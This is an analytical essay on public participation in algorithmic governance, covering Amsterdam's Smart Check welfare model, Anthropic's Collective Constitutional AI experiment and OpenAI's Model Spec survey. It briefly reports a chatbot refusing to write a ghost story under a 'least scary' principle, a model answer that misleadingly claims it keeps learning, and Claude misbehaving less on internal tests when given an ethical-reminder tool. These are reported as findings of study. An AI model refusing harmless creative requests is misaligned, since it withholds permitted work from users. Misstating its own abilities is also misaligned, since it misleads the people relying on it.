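Smart Check estimated how likely a welfare application was to need investigation. It was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's total assets, previous welfare applications and number of registered addresses. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry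 in the national Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third made the decision.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some group, the model could learn to flag that group too often. The data also made problems look much more common than they were. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

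The city tested the model for bias on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of each group, and the first version did not meet this standard.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
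| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but against Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row, because it was wrong more often when it flagged a Dutch applicant. A model generally cannot satisfy both measures when groups differ in how often their applications need investigating. The city chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

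The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of whose applications had a problem, and 100 people with non-Western nationalities, 60 of whose applications did. A model could learn to treat anything more common in the non-Western group as a warning sign. To prevent this, the developers would count each of that group's 60 problem cases as 0.83 of a case and each of its 40 clean cases as 1.25, so each set totals about 50. They would do the reverse for the Western group. Problem cases would then make up half of each group's weighted total, so inferring nationality would not help the model predict problems.

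In testing, reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened an existing gap that disadvantaged full-time parents.

### What the Participation Council objected to

The advisory body, the Participation Council, got its powers from a municipal ordinance, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015). It had up to 15 members, with at least a third of the seats reserved for welfare clients and most of the rest for organisations that represented them. It could advise the city's executive on request or on its own initiative, and the executive had to consider the advice explicitly. But it had no veto, which puts it on the placation rung of Arnstein's ladder. The ordinance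 also required the executive to make sure that clients did not suffer for serving on the council, so they could oppose the city without risking their income, whereas Rohingya refugees who refused registration had reason to fear losing their food.

City staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in autumn 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the late 1970s. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022, they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research website, lists their reasons.

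| What the Participation Council said | What the city then did |
|---|---|
| Treating age and some other variables as signs of fraud is discriminatory | Removed variables, including age |
| Processing this much personal data to find a few irregularities is disproportionate | Took more care to show responsible use of the data, but went on to score real applications |
| The city uses algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control | Put Smart Check in the public register, and told elected councillors about the pilot in the month it was due to start |
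| The city should stop | Continued |

The first objection is a request to adjust the model, which a data scientist can meet by deleting a column without changing the project's purpose. The objection in the last row is a refusal, because it rules out every version of the model. The objection about personal data also counts as a refusal, since handling data more carefully would not satisfy people who think the city has no good reason to process it this way.

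The adjustment got much further along the chain of six links than the refusal did. The city removed the variables, and the changed model later scored real applicants, so the input reached a system in use. As with ethnicity in the Nepal tool, nobody has shown how much removing the variables changed the results. The refusal stopped at the second link, where officials recorded it but did not change their decision.

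Benefit recipients elsewhere have also rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions, not just the details of how it is used, according to a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their fundamental rejection.

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. He said there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system and that the members feared another scandal. Even if he was right about their feelings, that did not rebut their argument about proportionality.

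### Two ideas of what is proportionate

The Participation Council pointed out that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone seemed excessive. The city also appealed to proportionality, claiming in the register that a more accurate model would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations.

Out of 1,000 welfare applications, caseworkers might flag 70 for investigation and find nothing wrong in at least 36. If a model found the same errors by flagging only 50, about 20 people would avoid a needless investigation, which was the city's aim. But the model would also have used the personal data of all 1,000 applicants to give them risk scores, including about 970 who had committed no fraud. Greater accuracy strengthens the city's case but does little to address the Participation Council's objection to this scoring.

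The figure of 3 per cent is not conclusive either, because caseworkers already read every application to find the same few cases, and the city was also looking for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. The city also had good reason to distrust the existing process. When it tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model, it found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreigners. Smart Check's reasoning was easier to inspect than a caseworker's, and the model was 20 per cent more accurate in internal tests. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

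The Participation Council's supporters worried about what happens when the model is wrong. Henk Kroon, who helps people with their claims at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought reweighting could not fix the problem, because a model that is fair to migrants overall can still be unfair to migrant women, and one that is fair to migrant women can still be unfair to those in certain neighbourhoods. He also questioned whether a city may use other people's past behaviour to judge what someone will do.

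Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that De Zwart's argument about overlapping groups applies equally to caseworkers. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust both methods, and does not show that the model was worse. The critics' more distinctive argument was about the city's priorities. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with constant demands for paperwork, officials' distrust of recipients, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

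### What happened in the pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in the spring and summer of 2023. The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but it increased them, and they were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. Lighthouse Reports does not give the share of applications the model flagged, so it is unclear how far that share exceeded the caseworkers' 7 per cent. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which the city could easily have corrected.

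The bias was harder to explain, because it had changed direction.

| Who did the screening | Who was wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in testing | Men and non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Men, with little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

In the pilot, women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. In the city's own, more favourable account, Open Research Amsterdam reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance is more convincing because Lighthouse published the underlying figures. However, both organisations had to compare the pilot with earlier screening, because the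 model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

"Biased" and "inconclusive" may both be fair descriptions of the gap between women and men. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged about 80 men and 98 women. A model equally likely to wrongly flag either sex would produce a gap this large by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the same relative gap would arise by chance only about one time in 30. A longer pilot could have settled the question, but it would have meant investigating more people because of a model that might be discriminating against them.

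### Why the city stopped

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that officials had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told councillors that it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm that turned out to contain "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. In April 2024, the city council agreed with his decision.

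The city dropped Smart Check because the pilot did not show that the model met the city's condition that it must not discriminate. The Participation Council had objected before the city found bias in the first model, but officials continued. They also planned to continue if the pilot succeeded, since the register entry described how staff would monitor the model afterward. Even a pilot that showed no discrimination would not have resolved the Participation Council's objection, which was to the experiment itself.

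The objection may still have had an indirect effect. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that officials ended the project as political pressure mounted, and Open Research Amsterdam says that the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. But councillors could have had the same concerns because of the childcare scandal or de Zwart's advice, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the recipients persuaded them.

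The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased. Van der Vliet was not surprised by either result, and said her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, not long after the model ended. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor, which former members may not join and which, like the old council, can only advise. Bodaar says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but if a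 future executive decides otherwise, welfare recipients will have no more power to prevent it than they had in 2022.

### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why agencies keep consulting people and then deploying systems largely unchanged. An agency has to account for its consultations and can account only for what it has documented, so it decides in advance what to record, such as attendance, coded feedback and proof of compliance. A request to secure the data fits these categories, but a demand not to build the system does not, so the agency leaves it out of the record. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", drawing on James Scott's work on how states simplify society to administer it. Well-meaning officials can fall into it, and more detailed records would not help if the categories stayed the same.

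Their evidence comes from 22 documents about three American cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an official document on a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment lists six community meetings. An evaluation lists staff, service providers, advocacy groups and others as participants, but not the families being scored. This is good evidence that an agency can use the word "community" for professionals, but weaker evidence that documentation filters out refusals, because the families were already missing from the meetings themselves.

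In Detroit, the activist Tawana Petty told the city council that police were using racially biased facial recognition on Black residents. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that, in the record, Petty's criticism of racial surveillance became a mere preference about public safety. But they take both statements from a news report, which cannot show what the official minutes left out, and they list opposition to the contract among what was documented. A simpler explanation is that the council heard the opponents and outvoted them. If so, better minutes would not have changed the result.

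Amsterdam, which is not one of Pandey and Saxena's cases, helps to separate these explanations. In its account, the city states plainly that the Participation Council wanted the algorithm stopped. That objection failed even though it was recorded, because the executive had to consider the advice but did not have to follow it. Pandey and Saxena are right, however, about which objections officials find easy to use. The city acted on the one it could turn into a list of variables. Elsewhere on its website, Open Research Amsterdam presents Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and says that the Participation Council "provided valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm", without mentioning in that sentence that the council's advice was to stop.

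Pandey and Saxena say that a single co-design process would disprove their argument if it gave a community real accountability over a deployed public system without outside legal authority. They found none in the literature they reviewed. But such cases would also be rare if agencies preferred to keep their power, regardless of what they recorded. A better test would be whether, among agencies with similar powers, those that publish refusals in full cancel more systems than those that sort comments into categories.

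Their practical advice, which does not depend on the theory, is to give people legal authority before a consultation starts. Oakland, California, has partly done this. Its city council must approve surveillance technology before the city acquires it. Before approving it, the council must consider the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. The commission cannot veto a purchase, and its nine volunteers had no full-time staff to help them get information from city departments. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had unlawfully withheld documents from them.

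Under a similar rule, Amsterdam's elected councillors would have had to consider the Participation Council's letter and hold a vote before the pilot. Instead, one councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, learned of Smart Check after the city had worked on it for years, and concluded that the city council was merely "being informed".

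## Anthropic's constitution written from public votes

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained two language models that differed only in their written principles. One was trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and the other on a constitution the researchers compiled from votes by about 1,000 American adults. Nobody has published such a comparison for the variables Amsterdam removed from Smart Check or for the ethnicity input in Nepal, so this experiment is much better evidence of how public input can affect a system.

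The model trained on the public's constitution was an experiment, not a product. But Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise to the constitution of Claude 3, which it did sell, so part of the public's input reached a deployed system.

### How a constitution trains a model

Developers often train a chatbot by having people compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one. Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed, gives part of this job to another model. The chatbot writes two answers to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a preference model to score any answer, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. To change the chatbot's behaviour, the developer can rewrite a principle instead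 of instructing a new team of raters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the method also makes a model's values easier for the public to understand and debate.

The constitution controlled only part of the training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that both models learned to be helpful from the same human ratings. The researchers applied the principles when training the models to be harmless, and used the same prompts for both. Anthropic's blog post on the experiment, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, calls this choice "likely a mistake". The public's constitution had principles about creativity and about accessibility for disabled people, which hardly help a grader judge responses to a prompt about how to break into a car. The experiment may therefore understate how much the public's principles could change a model.

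### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match for race. In pilots, people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements, so the researchers admitted only those who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had also read news about it. This left people who were affected by AI but took no interest in it without a vote. Huang and colleagues did not expect the screening to bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having read about AI and discussed it is a much stricter requirement than having heard of one product.

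Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They had to vote 30 times before adding one, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. In total, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give the average as 34, which is the number of votes per statement.)

The researchers had already influenced the result by writing 21 "seed statements" as examples of useful suggestions, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, since mainly the earliest voters would have seen them. However, at least nine of the 21 ended up in the public's constitution, some almost word for word. Participants voted for these ideas but did not come up with them.

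One of the main findings was that the public's constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's, but some of that overlap may come from the seed statements researchers supplied. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives two examples of the overlap. One is a principle about respecting human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment, which began as a seed statement that the researchers had based on Anthropic's text.

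After the vote came four more sets of decisions.

The Collective Intelligence Project reduced the 1,127 statements to 275, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that the training method could not carry out, such as for the AI to report illegal activity, keep up with current events, or be off limits to anyone with a criminal record. A grader that chooses between two answers cannot give a chatbot access to the news, so these statements would have been useless as principles. Anthropic could still have considered them as requests about its product, since a company can connect a model to a search engine or change who may open an account. Pandey and Saxena's complaint about agencies fits this step quite well, because the form of the exercise determined which requests counted. The exercise also started from the assumption that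 there would be a chatbot, since it invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers kept the 95 ideas from the public that had the broadest support. They wanted the two texts to be comparable, and they did not know whether the training would work with a much longer one. They acknowledged that there was no "true" number of ideas to include. The limit excluded more than half of the 275 statements.

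Three researchers merged similar statements from the public. For example, ten statements about objectivity and bias became four principles. An idea that appears in several principles has more influence on training, so merging reduced the weight of the ideas people had suggested most often. Anthropic's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". Anthropic wrote that keeping the public's duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that it was not sure merging was the right choice.

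Participants had written rules like "AI should be respectful", which the researchers turned into instructions for the grader. This can change a rule's meaning, because an instruction to choose the least or most of something sets no limit. One of the 75 principles reads, "Choose the response that is least scary." Whoever suggested it probably did not want chatbots to refuse to write ghost stories. But when the researchers asked for "a very scary story about death", the public's model apologised and declined, while Anthropic's wrote one.

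Participants might have noticed this problem if they had seen examples of model behavior, as people did in OpenAI's later survey on its Model Spec. They also had no say in what should happen when principles conflict. The public's constitution includes principles favoring the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible" and the least scary one, but no rule for choosing between them.

### How the consensus score treats minorities

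To decide which ideas had the broadest support, the researchers used group-aware consensus. Software first places participants on a map so that people who voted alike are close together, then divides the map into clusters. In this case it found two. The score for a statement *s* is the product, over all groups *g*, of the estimated probability that a member of the group agrees with it:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s)

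With two groups, the score is one group's rate of agreement multiplied by the other's. The cut-off of 95 ideas corresponded to a score of 0.723.

| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Kept |
| 90% | 80% | 0.72 | Dropped |
| 100% | 70% | 0.70 | Dropped |
| 95% | 40% | 0.38 | Dropped |

A statement fails if fewer than 72.3 per cent of either group support it, even if everyone in the other group agrees. This applies whatever the group's size, which guards against a majority outvoting everyone else. If group A had 900 members and group B had 100, the statement in the last row would have the support of almost 90 per cent of all participants but would still fail.

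There were too few votes to justify giving the cutoff between success and failure to three decimal places. The 275 statements averaged at most about 140 votes each, so perhaps 70 from each group. At that sample size, a measured score of 0.72 is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.82.

The rule that lets a group block a statement also makes it hard for a group to get what it needs. Suppose the last row is a request that 95 per cent of group A consider important. Group B may not be hostile to it. Perhaps 5 per cent disagreed and 55 per cent passed because they had never had the problem. But the formula counts only agreement, so passing lowers the score as much as disagreeing.

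The groups are clusters of opinion, not communities. Nobody belonged to group A because they were disabled, poor or Black, and the formula doesn't protect a community whose members are spread across both clusters. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone.

In a hypothetical vote, disabled people make up 10 per cent of each cluster. All of them reject a statement about how a chatbot should talk about disability, but 95 per cent of everyone else agrees with it. Agreement in each cluster is then 85.5 per cent, the score is 0.73, and the statement goes into the constitution. If instead all of them support a statement that only 60 per cent of everyone else supports, the score is 0.41 and the statement is left out. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as "a kind of rule by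 the majority", which is fair for a community like this one, although the majority has to be large.

Only people in the United States could vote, and by one measure the constitution they produced was less considerate of people elsewhere than Anthropic's own. Anthropic's had four principles about not harming or offending people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures, while the public's had none. The researchers' seed statements on respecting non-Western perspectives and on prioritising marginalised communities did not make the final text.

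Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how much participants agreed with one another, and suggest that public participation in AI might rise above partisan divisions. However, some of the agreement was about very little. The 75 principles include choosing the response that "has the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". Few people would vote against these, just as few people in New Haven would have voted against a health clinic. Where a real choice between values came up, both sides lost. One statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and the score eliminated both. (The researchers had written these two themselves, as seeds.)

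### What the public's principles changed

The researchers gave both models standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They also paid people to talk to two models at once and choose the answers they preferred. They converted these choices into chess-style Elo ratings, with an existing model, Claude Instant 1.2, set at zero.

| | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
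| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo), labelled "harmfulness" in the original table | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The public's constitution did not make the model noticeably less capable or helpful. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because both models learned helpfulness from the same human ratings.

Huang and colleagues label the last row "harmfulness" in their table but "harmlessness" in their text, and then conclude that people found Anthropic's version slightly more *helpful*. They probably meant harmlessness throughout, because the raters were choosing the answers they preferred. If so, a higher score is better, and the public's model did slightly worse. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer Anthropic's version about 53 per cent of the time. The paper describes this as only just statistically significant,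 whereas the earlier blog post reported no significant difference.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used a test called BBQ, with questions that cannot be answered from the information given. For example, a question might mention a grandmother and her grandson in a phone shop and ask which of them was confused by the phones. The right answer is that there is no way to tell, and picking the grandmother worsens a model's score. The public's model was less biased than the model trained on Anthropic's own constitution on all nine dimensions: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. It was also less biased than Claude Instant 1.2 on six of them. Anthropic called the difference between the two constitutions "clear but small".

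It is harder to say which principles were responsible. Huang and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain the large improvement on disability, but the model also improved greatly on physical appearance, which none of the 75 principles mentions. A more general explanation is that the public's repeated requests for facts, balance and objectivity made the model less likely to guess, and not guessing is the right answer on BBQ.

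The test of political opinions fits this explanation. It compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. Both models were closer to liberals than to conservatives, and the public's constitution did not shift that balance. It made the model's answers 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every group, apparently because the model declined to give an opinion more often. The comparison used only one finished model per constitution, so chance differences in training could also explain part of any small gap.

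Huang and colleagues also published answers in which the two models clearly differed.

| Prompt | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Was the moon landing faked? | No, with a summary of the evidence | No view on controversial claims |
| Is climate change real? | No judgement of its own, but an overwhelming scientific consensus that it is | No judgement |
| Should we ban dogfights to the death? | Yes, because they are cruel | No advice, and a change of subject |
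| Are you able to learn new things? | "Absolutely!" | No, only what it learned in training |

Most people would prefer the public's version of the first three answers. The last is worse because it gives the impression that the chatbot is always improving, when a chatbot like this does not get smarter as people talk to it. The answer fits the public's principle about "learning from mistakes and improvement" but conflicts with several others about honesty.

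Two of the researchers, who had read both constitutions, wrote prompts that they expected to bring out differences, so these examples show that the models could differ, not how often they did. In one example, the researchers asked each model whether it agreed with the principle of not giving information without high confidence in it, and they report that the public's model agreed. But its full answer, after praising accuracy, warned that withholding information because of low confidence "could limit transparency", which is nearly the opposite of the principle. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet measured how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

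Some of the models' behaviour had nothing to do with either constitution. Early versions of both responded to "hey" by apologising for their inappropriate and harmful previous responses. The researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training, a technical setting that the public had not voted on and would not have known to ask about. Anthropic added that the team might not have managed the training without close help from the method's inventors.

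Even with these reservations, the experiment identifies a likely cause, which the other cases could not. The researchers kept the data, training steps and random seeds the same, so the constitution's text is the most likely reason for the consistent difference in bias. But they tested the effect of the text, not of consulting people. An employee who had written the same 75 principles alone would have got the same model. The public contributed ideas that Anthropic's employees had left out.

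### One principle in Claude 3

Accessibility was one of those ideas. None of the 58 principles in Anthropic's constitution was about disabled people, but three statements on Polis said AI should be accessible, adaptable and understanding towards them. The researchers merged these statements into one principle, instructing the grader to prefer the answer that did this best.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it confirmed in an accompanying document, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, that it had added a principle from the public input process to Claude's constitution, to encourage respect for disability rights. Most of the other principles were the same as those Anthropic had published in May 2023, before the vote.

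This is a strong, documented case of decision influence, and it supports four links of the chain. The constitution from before the public input lacks the principle, the statements and votes are on public record, and the later constitution includes the principle. Anthropic used the later constitution to train a model that it then put on sale.

The fifth is likely but unproven. Anthropic says that the principle resulted in "lower model stereotype bias", but does not explain there how it separated this effect from those of the other changes in Claude 3. The experiment cannot isolate the effect either, because it replaced the whole constitution at once. A proper test would train the same model with and without the principle. It would also check how well each version provides the help disabled people actually ask for, such as a usable description of a web page for a blind user, which a bias score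 does not measure.

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution were missing from Anthropic's, and the company reported adopting only this one of them. The greatest difference between the two texts was the public's emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. Anthropic decided which of the public's principles would go into the real constitution, without a vote by participants. This puts the exercise on one of Arnstein's rungs of tokenism, even though it changed a decision.

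It is also unclear whether the principle came from disabled people, because the people who wrote the three statements may not have been disabled. The principle passed because both clusters of a general sample agreed with it. The method can serve a minority in this way when the majority already accepts its needs. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) says that developers could also tailor the method to specific communities. The experiment did not hold a vote among disabled people, which might have produced more detailed and less comfortable requests.

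### Who shaped the 2026 constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that replaced its list of standalone principles with a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have. The company had come to believe that a model needs to understand the reasons for its principles to cope with unfamiliar situations. Anthropic was already using the text before publishing it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the document in late 2025, and that Anthropic confirmed it had been part of the model's training.

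According to the acknowledgements, Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. Dozens of other employees commented, including Deep Ganguli, Esin Durmus and Alex Tamkin, three of the researchers behind the 2023 experiment. Anthropic also thanks 17 outside commenters by name, including the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the philosopher Will MacAskill, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a Catholic priest and a bishop. Several Claude models gave feedback on drafts and wrote first versions of some passages.

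Neither the acknowledgements nor the announcement mentions a public vote, a survey or the 2023 experiment. The three researchers may have brought lessons from it, but there is no record of what they suggested. Anthropic expects to seek feedback on future versions from experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

The disability principle stopped being a separate item when Anthropic abandoned the list. The value behind it could survive in the new constitution's broader passages about care and fairness, in Anthropic's more specific guidelines, or in behavior that later models learned from other training data. But Anthropic has not identified anything in the new text as coming from the public process, so there is no evidence for the sixth link. Researchers could look for evidence by giving the same accessibility requests to Claude 2.1, Claude 3 and a model trained on the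 new constitution.

The public's wish for balance has a closer counterpart in the new constitution. In 2023, participants asked for "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". Under the new constitution, Claude is meant to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth, according to Anthropic's May 2026 post *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. The resemblance is weak evidence that the participants influenced the constitution, since a company that sells a chatbot to people of every political persuasion has its own reasons to want balance.

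It would also be harder to hold a public vote on the new constitution. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that it is 84 pages long and written primarily for Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose precision over accessibility. People can agree or disagree with a one-sentence rule in a few seconds, but not with a long argument about how to weigh honesty against kindness. Researchers could still ask people to judge particular cases, then check whether the text leads to the answers those people prefer.

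Anthropic has instead consulted a wider range of experts. By May 2026, it had held discussions with clergy, ethicists and other thinkers from over 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and said it hoped the discussions "might inform" the constitution and the values it trains Claude to have. Brian Green, a technology ethicist who took part, told Scientific American that Anthropic's staff seemed to realise that the technology's power was "outstripping their in-house wisdom".

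These discussions have led to one experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had talked about how a mentor can act as an external conscience, so Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude then behaved badly much less often on several internal tests. Anthropic does not yet know whether the reminder or just the pause caused the improvement. It has not reported putting the tool into a product, and the people who inspired the tool were experts, not an affected community.

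In December 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask tens of thousands of Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that they came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. The exercise was about 80 times as large as the 2023 vote and far more international, but it left out people whom AI affects but who do not use Claude. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the research team's web page, says that the company uses the team's findings to change Claude's behaviour. However, users described their lives rather than voting on rules, and there is no set procedure for turning what they said into a sentence of the constitution. By contrast, anyone who suggested a rule in 2023 can look up its score in the published data and see whether it passed.

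## OpenAI's public survey on its Model Spec

In 2025, OpenAI showed people sample answers and tried to work out from their preferences what its rules should be. Participants in Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, had voted on rules without seeing how a chatbot would apply them.

OpenAI's work on public input began in May 2023 with a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. It gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. The teams produced research and prototypes rather than changes to ChatGPT. In January 2024, OpenAI said it would form a Collective Alignment team to collect public input and build it into its models. When it released a major update to the Model Spec a year later, OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had "directly informed some modifications", although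 the studies did not yet reflect a broad range of views.

### Judging answers instead of rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a more ambitious study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. All of them could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own languages.

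Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts from an imaginary user, without reading the Model Spec. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking, and rated some criteria for a good answer. They could also write their own criteria. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about how best to respond, and the existing model GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

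OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later post on the same data, reports that the prompts covered a dozen parts of the February 2025 Model Spec, including those on fairness, empathy, uncertainty, erotica and political manipulation.

To compare people's preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker. It gave the Spec to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) and told it to rank the same four answers by how well they followed the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed most on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

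### What 80 per cent agreement means

OpenAI concluded that people "largely agree with the Spec". But the respondents had never seen the Spec, so the survey measured how often they agreed with one model's interpretation of it.

A ranker can reach a high rate of agreement with participants without predicting their views on the values in dispute. OpenAI's post does not explain the calculation, but suppose it counted pairs of answers. Four answers make six pairs. If one answer is plainly bad, the ranker and the participant will both put it last and agree on the three pairs that include it. If the ranker orders the other three answers at random, it will match the participant on 1.5 of the remaining three pairs on average, for a total of 4.5 out of 6, or 75 per cent. OpenAI wanted its answers to represent realistic opinions, which should have kept out the worst ones, but an answer expressing an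 opinion that hardly anyone shares would raise the figure in the same way.

The level of agreement also depends on the choice of prompts. A survey about everyday requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet, would probably have found more agreement, and one about only erotica and political persuasion would have found less. The 80 per cent is an average over the prompts OpenAI selected, so it doesn't measure the share of ChatGPT's behaviour that the public approves of.

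The English requirement had little effect on who could join in Britain, but it probably had more in Japan or Mexico, where people who read English comfortably tend to be more educated than those who don't. If these English readers' views are also closer to those of the Americans in the sample, the survey would understate how much countries differ. OpenAI acknowledges that the requirement introduced selection bias.

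The largest uncertainty comes from the ranker, GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI had previously trained it on data about human preferences, and says this training probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. It might rank an answer first because it has learned that people like such answers, regardless of the Spec. The Spec leaves plenty of room for this because its wording can support several different rankings. OpenAI's example is the statement that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum".

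OpenAI's post does not report running the ranker without the Spec, which would be a simple control. If agreement fell from 80 per cent to 55, the Spec would explain most of the match. If it fell only to 78, the survey would mainly have shown that GPT-5 Thinking is good at guessing what people like.

### How disagreements became proposals

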